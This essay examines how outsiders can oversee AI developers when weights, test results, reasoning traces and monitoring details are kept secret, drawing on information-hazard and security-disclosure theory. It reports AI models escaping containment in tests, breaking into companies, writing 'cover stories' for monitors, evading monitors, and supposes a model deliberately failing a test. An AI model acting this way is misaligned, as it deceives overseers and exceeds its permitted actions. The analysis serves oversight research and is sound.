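# Oversight of AI by Many People When Dangerous Information Must Be Kept Secret

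## What is kept secret about AI, from whom, and why would many overseers need to see it?

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems keep much about them secret, and by late 2026 the secrets included some of the systems themselves. The November Axios news article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that these two American developers had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that many of their employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. In internal tests the models had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all.

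Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources, so readers cannot check the details. There is little doubt that the models exist. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disputed the central claim in the replies that Mills quoted. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

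Anyone can question a released model, try to trick it and publish what happened, but outsiders can do this with an internal model, one used only inside the company, only if the company agrees. Yet companies give internal models some of their most sensitive work. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) list AI research, making training data and maintaining the developer's own infrastructure. They warn that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, could tamper with safety research or poison the data the company uses to train later models.

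Published test results are not enough to show outsiders how companies use their models. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI. Based on that summer's incidents, Chan suspects that the evaluations companies publish before a release have not matched the conditions in which the companies used the model. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test for which OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off. Claude models hacked three companies in tests that ran without the monitoring Anthropic applies to its public versions. Even careful study of the public versions would not have covered the setups used in these tests.

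People who want outsiders to examine AI systems usually want many outsiders. An overseer is anyone who examines an AI system or its developer and can object, warn, block or correct. Distributed oversight is oversight shared among many overseers who do not answer to one another or to the developer. Most arguments for it assume that the overseers can see what they judge. Under restricted access, only selected, vetted overseers may see certain information, and the rest must judge without it. A vetted overseer has passed some screening and usually owes a duty of confidentiality. It is an open question how well the arguments for distributed oversight hold under restricted access, and the answer depends a good deal on what is kept secret and from whom.

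### What a developer can open or close

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's permission and can alter it, including by training it to drop its safeguards. A model is called open-weight if its developer lets anyone download the weights, and the developer cannot recall the copies once people have them.

Tests for dangerous capabilities measure how much a model can help with tasks such as making a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A developer can publish such a result in one sentence and keep the questions, answers and scores secret.

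A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Overseers read it for signs of cheating or deceit that the answer alone would not show. Traces are becoming less useful for this, and an overseer who has every trace may still not know how the model reached its answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that its GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is substantially harder to monitor this way than earlier models and can do many more tasks with no written reasoning. Some of Mills's sources also described unreleased models that write a "cover story" for whoever is watching.

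Security details cover how a company guards its weights against theft, what its monitoring systems look for and what they miss. Charnock and colleagues separate these from a company's methods for shaping a model's behaviour in training. A description of the training methods will seldom reveal a specific weakness that someone could exploit, but a description of the monitors might. Charnock and colleagues also give the best evidence for letting outsiders see the monitors. David Rein, of the nonprofit evaluator METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave government testers in Britain and the United States non-public versions of their safety filters. The testers found ways past the filters, which the companies then closed.

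Safety evidence is the test results, logs and arguments that support a claim that a system is safe. It overlaps with everything above except the weights. If a company claims that its monitors would catch a model attempting sabotage, the evidence will consist largely of test scores, reasoning traces and descriptions of the monitors, some of which will be risky to publish. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, it used a version with five passages that the public version left out.

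### Who might see it

The first group who may see secret information is the developer's own staff, though a company may limit a model or a file to some of them. The second is vetted overseers. These include evaluators such as METR and, since autumn 2026, embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company with access much like an employee's. Overseers also have to keep secrets from one another. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename.

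Governments see some things that neither of these groups controls. California's law SB 53 requires large developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Charnock and colleagues note that the law does not specify what information about those models the summaries should include.

Developers also keep information from rival companies and the public, and they cannot publish to one without publishing to the other. A document on an open website reaches citizens, journalists and academics, but also competitors, criminals and foreign intelligence services. The public therefore does not see many things that nobody particularly wanted to hide from it.

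Charnock and colleagues propose handling this with two reports, a redacted, high-level one for the public and a fuller private one for regulators and trusted third parties. Davies and Bearman propose something similar for reasoning traces, with access for accredited researchers, governments and embedded evaluators. Both proposals are sensible, but they leave most potential overseers with only the summary. Charnock and colleagues accept that, for now, the developer also decides which report a given fact goes in.

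### Three motives for secrecy

A developer may keep information secret because its spread would endanger the public, because it would help a competitor, or because it is embarrassing. Anthropic gives the first two reasons in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), saying that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could be useful to malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues group the risks of disclosure for developers into security, intellectual property and public relations, which closely match all three reasons.

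A single decision to withhold information often serves several of these motives. When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and withheld the raw trace. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) cites user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to keep the trace usable for monitoring, but does not indicate how much each counted. Davies and Bearman, writing two years later, add that traces sometimes contain dangerous information that does not appear in the final answer, so withholding them also protects the public.

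A case from November 2026 is harder to classify. METR had studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, under an agreement that let the company redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions. The company said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That aim looks commercial, but someone who thinks a faster race between developers is itself dangerous could defend the same redactions on grounds of public safety. Charnock and colleagues do worry that figures on a company's use of computing power might push rivals to speed up. Readers of the published version cannot tell which motive led to the redactions, though METR was free to report its overall conclusions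 about risk and the fact that redactions had occurred.

Companies may keep information about AI secret to avoid embarrassment, though they are unlikely to give that as the reason. Charnock and colleagues expect developers to be reluctant to reveal governance that looks inadequate or tests that show weak safeguards. They add that a company that must publish whatever it finds may decide not to look very hard. They propose letting outside reviewers keep some findings confidential, so that the company has less to fear from an honest review. This may well work, but vetted overseers would then sometimes keep findings secret that threaten only the company's reputation.

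Each motive for secrecy would, on its own, justify withholding information from different people. Danger is a reason to keep an attack method from the public, but hardly ever from a screened specialist who is checking the defences. Commercial advantage is a reason to keep information from rivals and anyone who might pass it to them. Embarrassment is no reason for an overseer to look away, whether or not confidential reviews are a good way to gain access. If a developer labels all three kinds of information "confidential", it is impossible to tell who has been excluded for a good reason.

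### Why many overseers

The case for distributed oversight is really five arguments, from different traditions, and they ask for different things.

| Argument | Access it assumes |
|---|---|
| Many judges err less than one | Each judge sees enough evidence to do better than chance, and judges independently |
| Different minds find different faults | People with unlike training and methods can examine the system and its records for themselves |
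| Claims must be open to criticism by anyone | Anyone who doubts a claim can get at the evidence and methods behind it |
| Power must answer to those subject to it | The people affected can learn what the developer decided and why |
| Power should be dispersed | Many parties can hold or run capable models, beyond reading about them |

Oversight by a hundred vetted specialists might fully address the first argument without addressing the third at all. The last argument has little to do with information, because even an excellent report on a company's model would not much help someone who fears that the model will give that company a decisive advantage over everyone else.

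### A 60-page report

In a hypothetical case, a developer has trained a model but not released it. In tests, the model finds flaws in widely used software and writes working attacks that exploit them, faster than the company's own specialists can. The staff write a 60-page report.

Pages 1 to 5 summarise the findings and conclude that the company can safely keep using the model internally. Pages 6 to 20 give the test results, with success rates for each kind of software. Pages 21 to 35 describe 40 unrepaired flaws and include the attack code. Pages 36 to 43 reproduce reasoning traces from the successful attempts. Pages 44 to 51 explain how the company guards the weights and monitors the model. The last nine pages give the argument that internal use is safe, and page 55 records three trials in which the monitors missed a forbidden action.

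Something close to this arrangement exists. Anthropic published a redacted risk report in August 2026 and gave METR a private version along with much other non-public material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. It disagreed on one point, as it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

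The developer would be tempted to do much the same with the invented report, publishing pages 1 to 5 and showing the rest to a few vetted people. The public would then see the conclusion but none of the grounds for it. Who should see each of the other 55 pages depends on what the page contains and what the reader could do with it. The people who maintain the 40 flawed programs need to learn quickly about the flaws in their own programs, but not about those in the others. A government would want pages 21 to 35 to protect its own networks, and might also want to use them to attack another country's. A rival could train a model on the traces. Page 55 would embarrass the company and help a thief, but it is also the page an overseer would most want to see before accepting the conclusion on page 5.

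## Which information about AI is dangerous to publish?

Whether the public should see a given page of the 60-page report depends first on what harm reading it could cause. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named this kind of harm an "information hazard", which he defined as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. His definition leaves out false information, though that does harm too.

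### Data, ideas, attention and templates

Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The clearest AI example is the weights of a model that can write attack code, because anyone who has the file can use the model without understanding how the developer made it.

An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without details. A skilled person may need only the idea, or sometimes only the knowledge that something can be done. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, but it could not hide that training a model to reason at length worked. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1 130 days behind the first publicly available closed model (one whose weights the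 developer keeps) with an equal score. That places the closed model's release in September 2024, the month o1 launched. DeepSeek may already have been working on the method, so it is hard to know how much time o1's release saved it.

Attention hazards can arise even when every fact is already public. There are many ways to do harm, and an attacker has to search for an effective one. A table showing which of 50 textbook attacks a model helped with most would shorten the search. Bostrom points out that the better defenders get at identifying their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy.

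A template hazard comes from an example that people can copy, such as a bad role model. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding agent to spy on about 30 organisations. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work with largely open-source tools, and the campaign was new in how the group organised it. A public account of the campaign warns likely victims, but it also shows other groups an effective way to organise one.

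Bostrom also sorts hazards by their effects. His categories include enemy hazards, intellectual property hazards and embarrassment hazards, which match the three motives for secrecy quite closely. He argues that the best response to a hazard is often to do nothing, because information does so much good and policies that restrict it have often served special interests.

### What a bare warning costs

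A developer who announces a danger but withholds the details can still create an attention hazard, because attackers learn from the announcement where a search would be worthwhile. Bostrom adds that an adversary who notices someone concealing an idea may infer that it is valuable.

In the first week of December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, working separately with unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. Even the dates could help outsiders guess how capable a model must be to repeat the work.

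Three days earlier, US agencies had issued their own warning. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies referred to discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but did not say which. The National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to resist future quantum computers.

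Specialists began filling in the gaps the same day. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from the wording which methods were probably weak. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) was less confident, because some of the choices behind that inference were already in the agency's older guidance. Attackers can read the guidance just as closely. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) believes that the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy, and that everyone else must work from "analysis and breadcrumbs".

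Withholding information can also do harm. In November, rumours spread for two weeks that an AI model had secretly broken widely used encryption. Anthropic published the research on 30 November, which helped to correct this false alarm. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reported that the result was theoretical and had no immediate consequences for existing systems. The research was separate from the discoveries behind the December warning.

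The December warning was probably justified, because people can act on it without the details. Replacement standards exist, and Anthropic and OpenAI say these don't have the same weaknesses. Hurst similarly points out that people don't have to settle which reading is correct to know what to do next. It would be harder to justify announcing that a model can help design a pathogen for which no vaccine is possible. Attackers would learn where to look, and hospitals could do little with the information.

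### Four questions to ask before publishing

Whether a piece of information is too dangerous to publish depends mostly on how much more harm publication would let people do than they already can, how much it would help defenders, whether the publisher could undo publication, and how long the information would stay secret if it were not published.

The added harm is called marginal risk. A chatbot that repeats what is in a library book adds almost none, even if the book is alarming. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a six-step method for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, lists the steps. The assessor specifies the threat, the risk that would exist without open models, and the defences that would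 exist without them. The assessor then gives evidence of the added risk, analyses how hard it would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found that research at the time was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons.

The evidence on cyberattacks is now much better. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, assessed Kimi K3, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot was about to publish. Woodward and Rogoyski report that on 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in a browser component, K3 never achieved the most severe kind of break-in, while the most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20. In a simulated company network, K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models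 did so six or seven times. Releasing the weights of one of those closed models would therefore have added a lot of risk, much more than releasing a second model like K3. Because the testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, the comparison is a good guide to what would follow if those models' weights got out, but a poor guide to how the models behaved for customers.

How much a publication helps defenders is harder to estimate, because the same document may also help attackers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) compares the two effects. Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have discovered the same thing anyway, or if they lack the skill and resources to use it. The attackers who gain most are those who can apply a result but could not have found it themselves. Defenders gain if the knowledge is new to them,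 a remedy exists, and they can get it to everyone who needs it at an acceptable cost.

On this account, it is often right to publish a software flaw, at least once the maker has had time to prepare a patch, because the maker can send the patch to users automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Nuclear engineering research is more dangerous still to publish, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help people defend themselves, for example by building a bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively judged AI research more dangerous to publish than software flaws, because they expected AI misuse to exploit social habits that are very hard to change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone.

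By 2026 much of the concern had moved to hacking, where AI has weakened the reason for thinking that disclosure favours defence. *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI's list of its own findings, includes an October 2026 test in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Publishing even something as defensive as a security fix can therefore give attackers what they need. AI probably also enlarges the group that gains most from publication, because people who could not have applied a technical paper themselves can ask a model to do it.

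Whether a publisher can undo a decision depends on what it released. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to obtain licences before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. No developer could disable weights that people had already downloaded, or withdraw a document they had already copied. A developer can publish later what it withholds today, which is a reason to wait in doubtful cases, provided that someone revisits the decision.

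Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument that researchers may as well publish because someone else soon will. Every group in a field could use this argument, and then every group would publish. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. I think this advice is compatible with forecasting how long a secret will last, since defenders need the forecast to know how quickly to work.

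### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI made an early judgement of this kind in February 2019, when it held back the weights of the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 because people might use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It released the model in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". "Responsible disclosure" is a term from computer security, where the person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker first and the public later.

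Shevlane and Dafoe describe how critics of withholding GPT-2 drew on the same field. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first objected that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published a model, he said that they were dangerous and that researchers needed access to build defences. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that holding it back was futile. OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November 2019.

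The students' success is good evidence that the secret could not have lasted long, but weaker evidence that the delay was pointless. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that one should consider all the likely wrongdoers, many of whom have less skill and computing power than two computer science students. Still, secrecy could only postpone misuse, and readers' trust in what they read could not be patched like a software flaw in the meantime.

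Developers of models far stronger than GPT-2 now release weights faster. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its paid service on 23 October 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), published that day, noted that Moonshot had promised the weights by 4 November. Moonshot released them on that date, after 12 days, compared with about nine months for GPT-2.

### How long a capability stays exclusive

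Once a capability is in a model that anyone can download, its first developer can no longer control who has it. The lag between closed and open-weight models is therefore a rough estimate of how long secrecy can last. Raschka calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

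Those figures come from a general index. The lag is longer for hacking. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lag also varies by test. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six on tests with public ones, possibly because developers tune their models to the public questions.

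Rivals with closed models may catch up sooner than this suggests, as the separate discoveries at Anthropic and OpenAI show. But Raschka counts only public models, and a company may have reached the same level privately months earlier. Running a very large open-weight model also takes expensive hardware. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best performance reaches consumer machines within a year.

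The debate about Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, still matters, although *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that open-weight progress had overtaken it. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Defenders can repair many flaws in six months, but replacing the world's encryption takes longer. A presidential order of June 2026 gave US agencies until 2035 to finish replacing theirs, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. If open-weight models can find the new weaknesses within a year or two, much of that work will come too late. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish replacing the encryption in their own systems in the first half of 2027.

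### Weights, test results, reasoning traces and safety evidence

The case for withholding a model's weights is strong when the model is well ahead of the open ones, because publishing them would add a lot of risk and could not be undone. Safeguards trained into the model offer little reassurance. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation. Defenders would benefit from having the weights, but a developer can let many of them use the model without sharing the weights. The case is much weaker for a model that only matches what people can already download. The benefits that Kapoor and colleagues list, including innovation, competition and transparency, will then often outweigh the small added risk.

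Summaries of capability results are usually safe to publish. Defenders can use a success rate to judge how urgent their work is, while an attacker gets little practical help from it. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, so network owners had some notice of what anyone would soon be able to run. The test questions and successful answers need more care, particularly in biology, where a correct answer may itself be a data hazard.

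Reasoning traces are harder to judge. Developers hide them partly to stop rivals from imitating their models. A trace sets out the steps that led to an answer, so a competitor can train its own model on many traces to produce similar steps, a technique called distillation. This works better than training on the answers alone. Developers also hide traces to keep them useful for monitoring. If customers saw every trace, a developer would be tempted to train the model to write presentable ones, and the model might learn to leave bad intentions out of the text while still acting on them. Some traces also contain dangerous details that the answer leaves out.

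Overseers want traces because a test score can mislead. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that traces help evaluators distinguish a real limit on a model's ability from a refusal or apparent underperformance. Suppose a model fails a test of dangerous biology. The failure is reassuring if the trace shows that the model was confused, but alarming if it shows that the model found the right answer and decided to give a wrong one. An evaluator who saw only the answers would record the same score in both cases.

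The worry that rivals will use reasoning traces to imitate a model justifies withholding large collections of traces. It is a poor reason to publish none, since distillation works best with many examples. The worry is also less compelling than it was in 2024. Willison obtained Kimi K3.1 Pro's reasoning trace through Moonshot's ordinary paid service, so competitors can already collect traces from a model nearly as good as the best. A developer could remove the hazardous passages and publish a small random sample, since readers would learn much less from examples the developer chose.

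Safety evidence has to be classified piece by piece, because some of it is more dangerous to publish than the rest. The reasoning that connects test results to a conclusion about safety will rarely help an attacker. Details of how a model got past a monitor might help one, at least until the developer fixes the monitor, which is a reason to delay publishing them.

### Sorting the 60 pages

Applied to the hypothetical report on a model that finds and exploits software flaws, the four questions give something like this:

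| Pages | What attackers would gain | What defenders and overseers would gain | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5, summary | News that such a model is possible | A reason to speed up repairs | Publish |
| 6–20, test results | A guide to the weakest kinds of software | A guide to where repairs are most urgent | Publish overall rates now and the breakdown later |
| 21–35, flaws and attack code | Ready-made attacks | The means to repair each program | Tell each program's maintainers privately, and publish after users have updated |
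| 36–43, reasoning traces | Methods that work on other flaws | Evidence of how the model works and what it intends | Show to vetted overseers |
| 44–51, security | Help in stealing the weights or evading the monitors | A way to check the protections | Show to vetted overseers |
| 52–60, safety argument | Little, apart from how the monitors failed | The grounds for the conclusion on page 5 | Publish, without the method behind the three missed actions |

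The developer can deal with page 55 by publishing that its monitors missed a forbidden action in three trials, along with the total number of trials, without explaining how the model did it. A thief would learn almost nothing from these numbers. If the developer withheld them too, it would most likely be to avoid embarrassment.

The developer should withhold pages 21 to 35 for longer than it would have needed to a few years ago. Epoch AI's Firefox result implies that the danger is greatest when the maintainers publish a fix, because attackers can then use it to work out the flaw while users are still waiting for the update. Some users will never install the fix, so the developer should wait until most have.

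Repairing the 40 flaws would not make the traces on pages 36 to 43 safe to publish, because the methods in them would also work on flaws nobody has found yet. The traces will become less dangerous as open-weight models become able to do the same things unaided. Based on current figures for hacking, that could take six or seven months from the release of a comparable closed model, so the developer should set a date to review those pages again.

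## Does hiding how an AI system is built and protected make it safer?

Pages 44 to 51 of the hypothetical report explain how the developer guards its model's weights and monitors what the model does. Many computer security specialists would be suspicious of keeping these pages from the public, even though it looks like ordinary caution. In their field, designers who relied on hiding how a system worked have often ended up with a weak one.

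### Secret keys and public designs

The suspicion of secret designs began with ciphers. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that an enemy should be able to steal a military cipher system without causing trouble. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key. A key is a short secret, such as a password, that its owner can replace quickly if it leaks. A design is much harder to replace, and it will probably leak eventually because so many people have to know it.

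Openness also lets more people look for faults. As the programmer Eric Raymond put it, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." But the security writer Bruce Schneier has pointed out that open code is safer only if people actually study it and its developers promptly fix any faults found.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, apply the lessons of this history to AI. "Security by obscurity" means relying on secrecy about how a system works as its main protection. They concede that hiding a well-built system's design can make an attack harder, since the attacker must first work it out. They object to depending on secrecy because it creates a false sense of security and, over decades, has tended to leave designs weaker. They want AI developers to adopt several practices from computer security: inviting outsiders to look for flaws, protecting those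 who report them, having flaws reported to the developer before the public, and stating plainly which threats a system does not protect against. The terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the research that would find these flaws.

Their most convincing case is anonymised data. Companies and governments used to publish records of films watched or searches made with the names removed, assuming nobody could tell whose they were. Some experts had doubts, but practice changed only after researchers identified real people in the published data. The research also led to better mathematical tools for protecting privacy. Openness about the flaws improved the field, although nobody could take back the data already released.

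Hall and colleagues do not argue that developers should publish every detail. They also accept that the comparison with computer security has limits, because some people fear that spreading AI tools widely could endanger humanity's survival, a fear that has never arisen in computer security. They make a strong case for outside scrutiny, but they don't establish whether it has to be public.

### Why opening a system might change nothing

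Openness makes flaws easier to find, both for people who want to fix them and for people who want to exploit them. Ross Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) showed that these two effects cancel out in an idealised model. Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, took the model from research on how software becomes more reliable as people test it.

Suppose testers working at random would find a flaw at an average rate of *r* times per hour. The chance that the flaw survives *t* hours of testing is e^(−*rt*). A flaw that takes ten minutes to find on average has about one chance in 400 of surviving the first hour, while a flaw that takes 1,000 hours will almost certainly survive it. Testers therefore remove the obvious flaws early, and progress slows because the remaining ones are harder to find.

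After *t* hours of testing a large program with many flaws, further testing finds new flaws at a rate of roughly *K*/*t* per hour, where *K* is a constant that is smaller for better-written code. The average wait for the next flaw is therefore about *t*/*K* hours. If *K* is 1, anyone who examines a program after 1,000 hours of testing will need about another 1,000 hours to find a flaw, whether they mean to fix it or exploit it.

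Now suppose the developer hides the source code, the program as its programmers wrote it, and this makes every flaw take five times as long to find. Anderson used this factor in a later paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. If the testers also had to work without the code, their 1,000 hours achieved only as much as 200 hours with it. An attacker who had the code would then find a flaw in about 200 hours. Without the code, the attacker needs five times as long, which is 1,000 hours again.

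In general, if hiding the code makes flaws λ times harder to find, the rate of discovery is (1/λ) × *K*/(*t*/λ), which is still *K*/*t*. The factor λ cancels because it slows both sides equally. The tie breaks if only one side has the code, or if openness attracts more testers:

| Who has the source code | Testing done, in hours with the code | Average time for an attacker to find a flaw |
|---|---|---|
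| Testers and attackers | 1,000 | 1,000 hours |
| Neither | 200 | 1,000 hours |
| Testers only | 1,000 | 5,000 hours |
| Everyone, with outsiders adding 9,000 hours of testing | 10,000 | 10,000 hours |

Secrecy gives a developer a fivefold advantage when its own testers have the code and attackers do not. Openness does better only if it leads outsiders to add more than four times as much testing as the developer's staff do.

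Anderson thought the developer's advantage would usually be short-lived for commercial software, because tens of thousands of customers trying an early version without seeing the code would soon do far more testing than the staff had done. This reasoning fits a public chatbot fairly well, but it fits poorly for a monitor that runs only inside a company, since outsiders can't test it unless the company lets them in. Secrecy can give such a monitor real protection, but its quality then depends on how hard a few people try to break it.

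The result assumes that a system has enough flaws for statistics to apply, that the flaws are independent and identically distributed, that testers find them at random, and that someone fixes each flaw as soon as it is found. Anderson did not believe real systems meet these conditions. The result is useful because anyone who thinks openness or secrecy is safer in a particular case has to explain which condition fails.

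Flaws are often related, so finding one makes others easier to find. For about 20 years, few people outside the payment industry paid attention to the processors that protect bank card PINs. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Secrecy had probably delayed the attacks, but it had also let banks keep relying on a weak design.

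### When secrecy works

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on government computer security in the Clinton White House, tried to explain why programmers and soldiers disagree sharply about secrecy. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, Swire (2004) told a security mailing list that both "no security through obscurity" and "loose lips sink ships" were often wrong.

*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) compares two hidden defences. One is a pit covered with leaves, which may well catch the first intruder, but later intruders who saw or heard about the fall will walk around it. The other is a hidden camera, which intruders can pass many times without learning where it is. Most defences in computing are more like the pit, since attackers can probe a firewall or a popular program repeatedly with little effort and tell one another what they find. A defender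 can make the pit useful again by moving it unpredictably between attacks.

The comparison applies fairly well to AI monitoring. When a filter refuses a request, the user can tell that the request triggered it, so users can gradually learn where the filter's limits are. Users learn much less from a monitor that silently flags conversations for later review. Secrecy about a silent monitor should therefore last longer than secrecy about a filter, as long as the company's responses don't reveal too much.

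In 2004 Swire turned these ideas into a model, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises. Under this model, the right choice depends on how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. Openness, which programmers prefer, is right when disclosure would mainly help defenders, and secrecy, which the military prefers, is right when it would mainly help attackers. Information that would help both a lot should be shared among defenders, and information that would help neither much is effectively public already.

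Disclosure helps defenders little in a military setting, because an army knows who its own people are and can order them to improve a defence. It helps more when a system has many unconnected users and nobody can inform only the friendly ones or make them install a fix. Guarding model weights inside an AI company is much closer to the military case. A flaw in an open-weight model that thousands of businesses have built into their products is closer to a flaw in ordinary software, at least when the businesses want it fixed.

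### What breaks the tie for AI

People who run a model do not always want its flaws fixed, and this matters most once the weights are public. A business will gladly install a corrected version of a model that leaks its customer records, but someone who wants to make weapons will keep the old copy if a flaw lets them get past the safeguards. In that case, Anderson's assumption that someone fixes every flaw is wrong, and attackers benefit. This is another reason to withhold the weights of a dangerous model. It is a much weaker reason to hide the safeguards of a model that stays on the developer's own computers, because the developer can still change them.

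Fixing a weakness in an AI model may be difficult, however. A programmer can often remove a software bug by rewriting a few lines, but nobody wrote a trained model's weights by hand. The developer has to train the model further or put a filter around it, and variants of the same attack may still work. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest asking whether a weakness is fundamental to a system or could be removed with a fairly superficial change. Hall and colleagues mention Sam Marks's suggestion that AI is better compared to biosecurity, where there may be no quick remedy, than to computer security.

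Anderson gives the extreme case of a system with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find on its own. An attacker needs only one of them, and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spent a million hours would fix about 1,000 flaws, so the chance that the attacker's flaw is among them is only one in 1,000. Anderson credits Eric Rescorla's 2004 paper *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* with the conclusion that publishing and fixing such flaws may do net harm, because the repaired systems are hardly any safer and those still waiting for the repair become trivial to attack.

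Trained models may well be closer to this extreme than most software, since they accept almost any text as input. If so, publishing a long list of successful attacks on a model would do little for its safety. Publishing how often such attacks succeed would still help customers and overseers decide how far to rely on the safeguards. Unlike the makers of locks and vaccines, a developer that runs its own model can also add a safeguard, such as a filter, for every user at once.

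Automated search for security weaknesses has changed the argument less than one might expect. In April 2026, the scheduling software company Cal.com closed its source code. Its co-founder Pumfleet explained in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why* that anyone can now set an AI to scan open code for weaknesses, and that being open source is increasingly "like giving attackers the blueprints to the vault". Discourse (2026), which makes software for online forums, replied that AI can also probe a closed product from outside, so closing the code mainly reduces the number of defenders who can examine it. Discourse's latest monthly release had fixed 50 security issues that the company's own AI scans had found.

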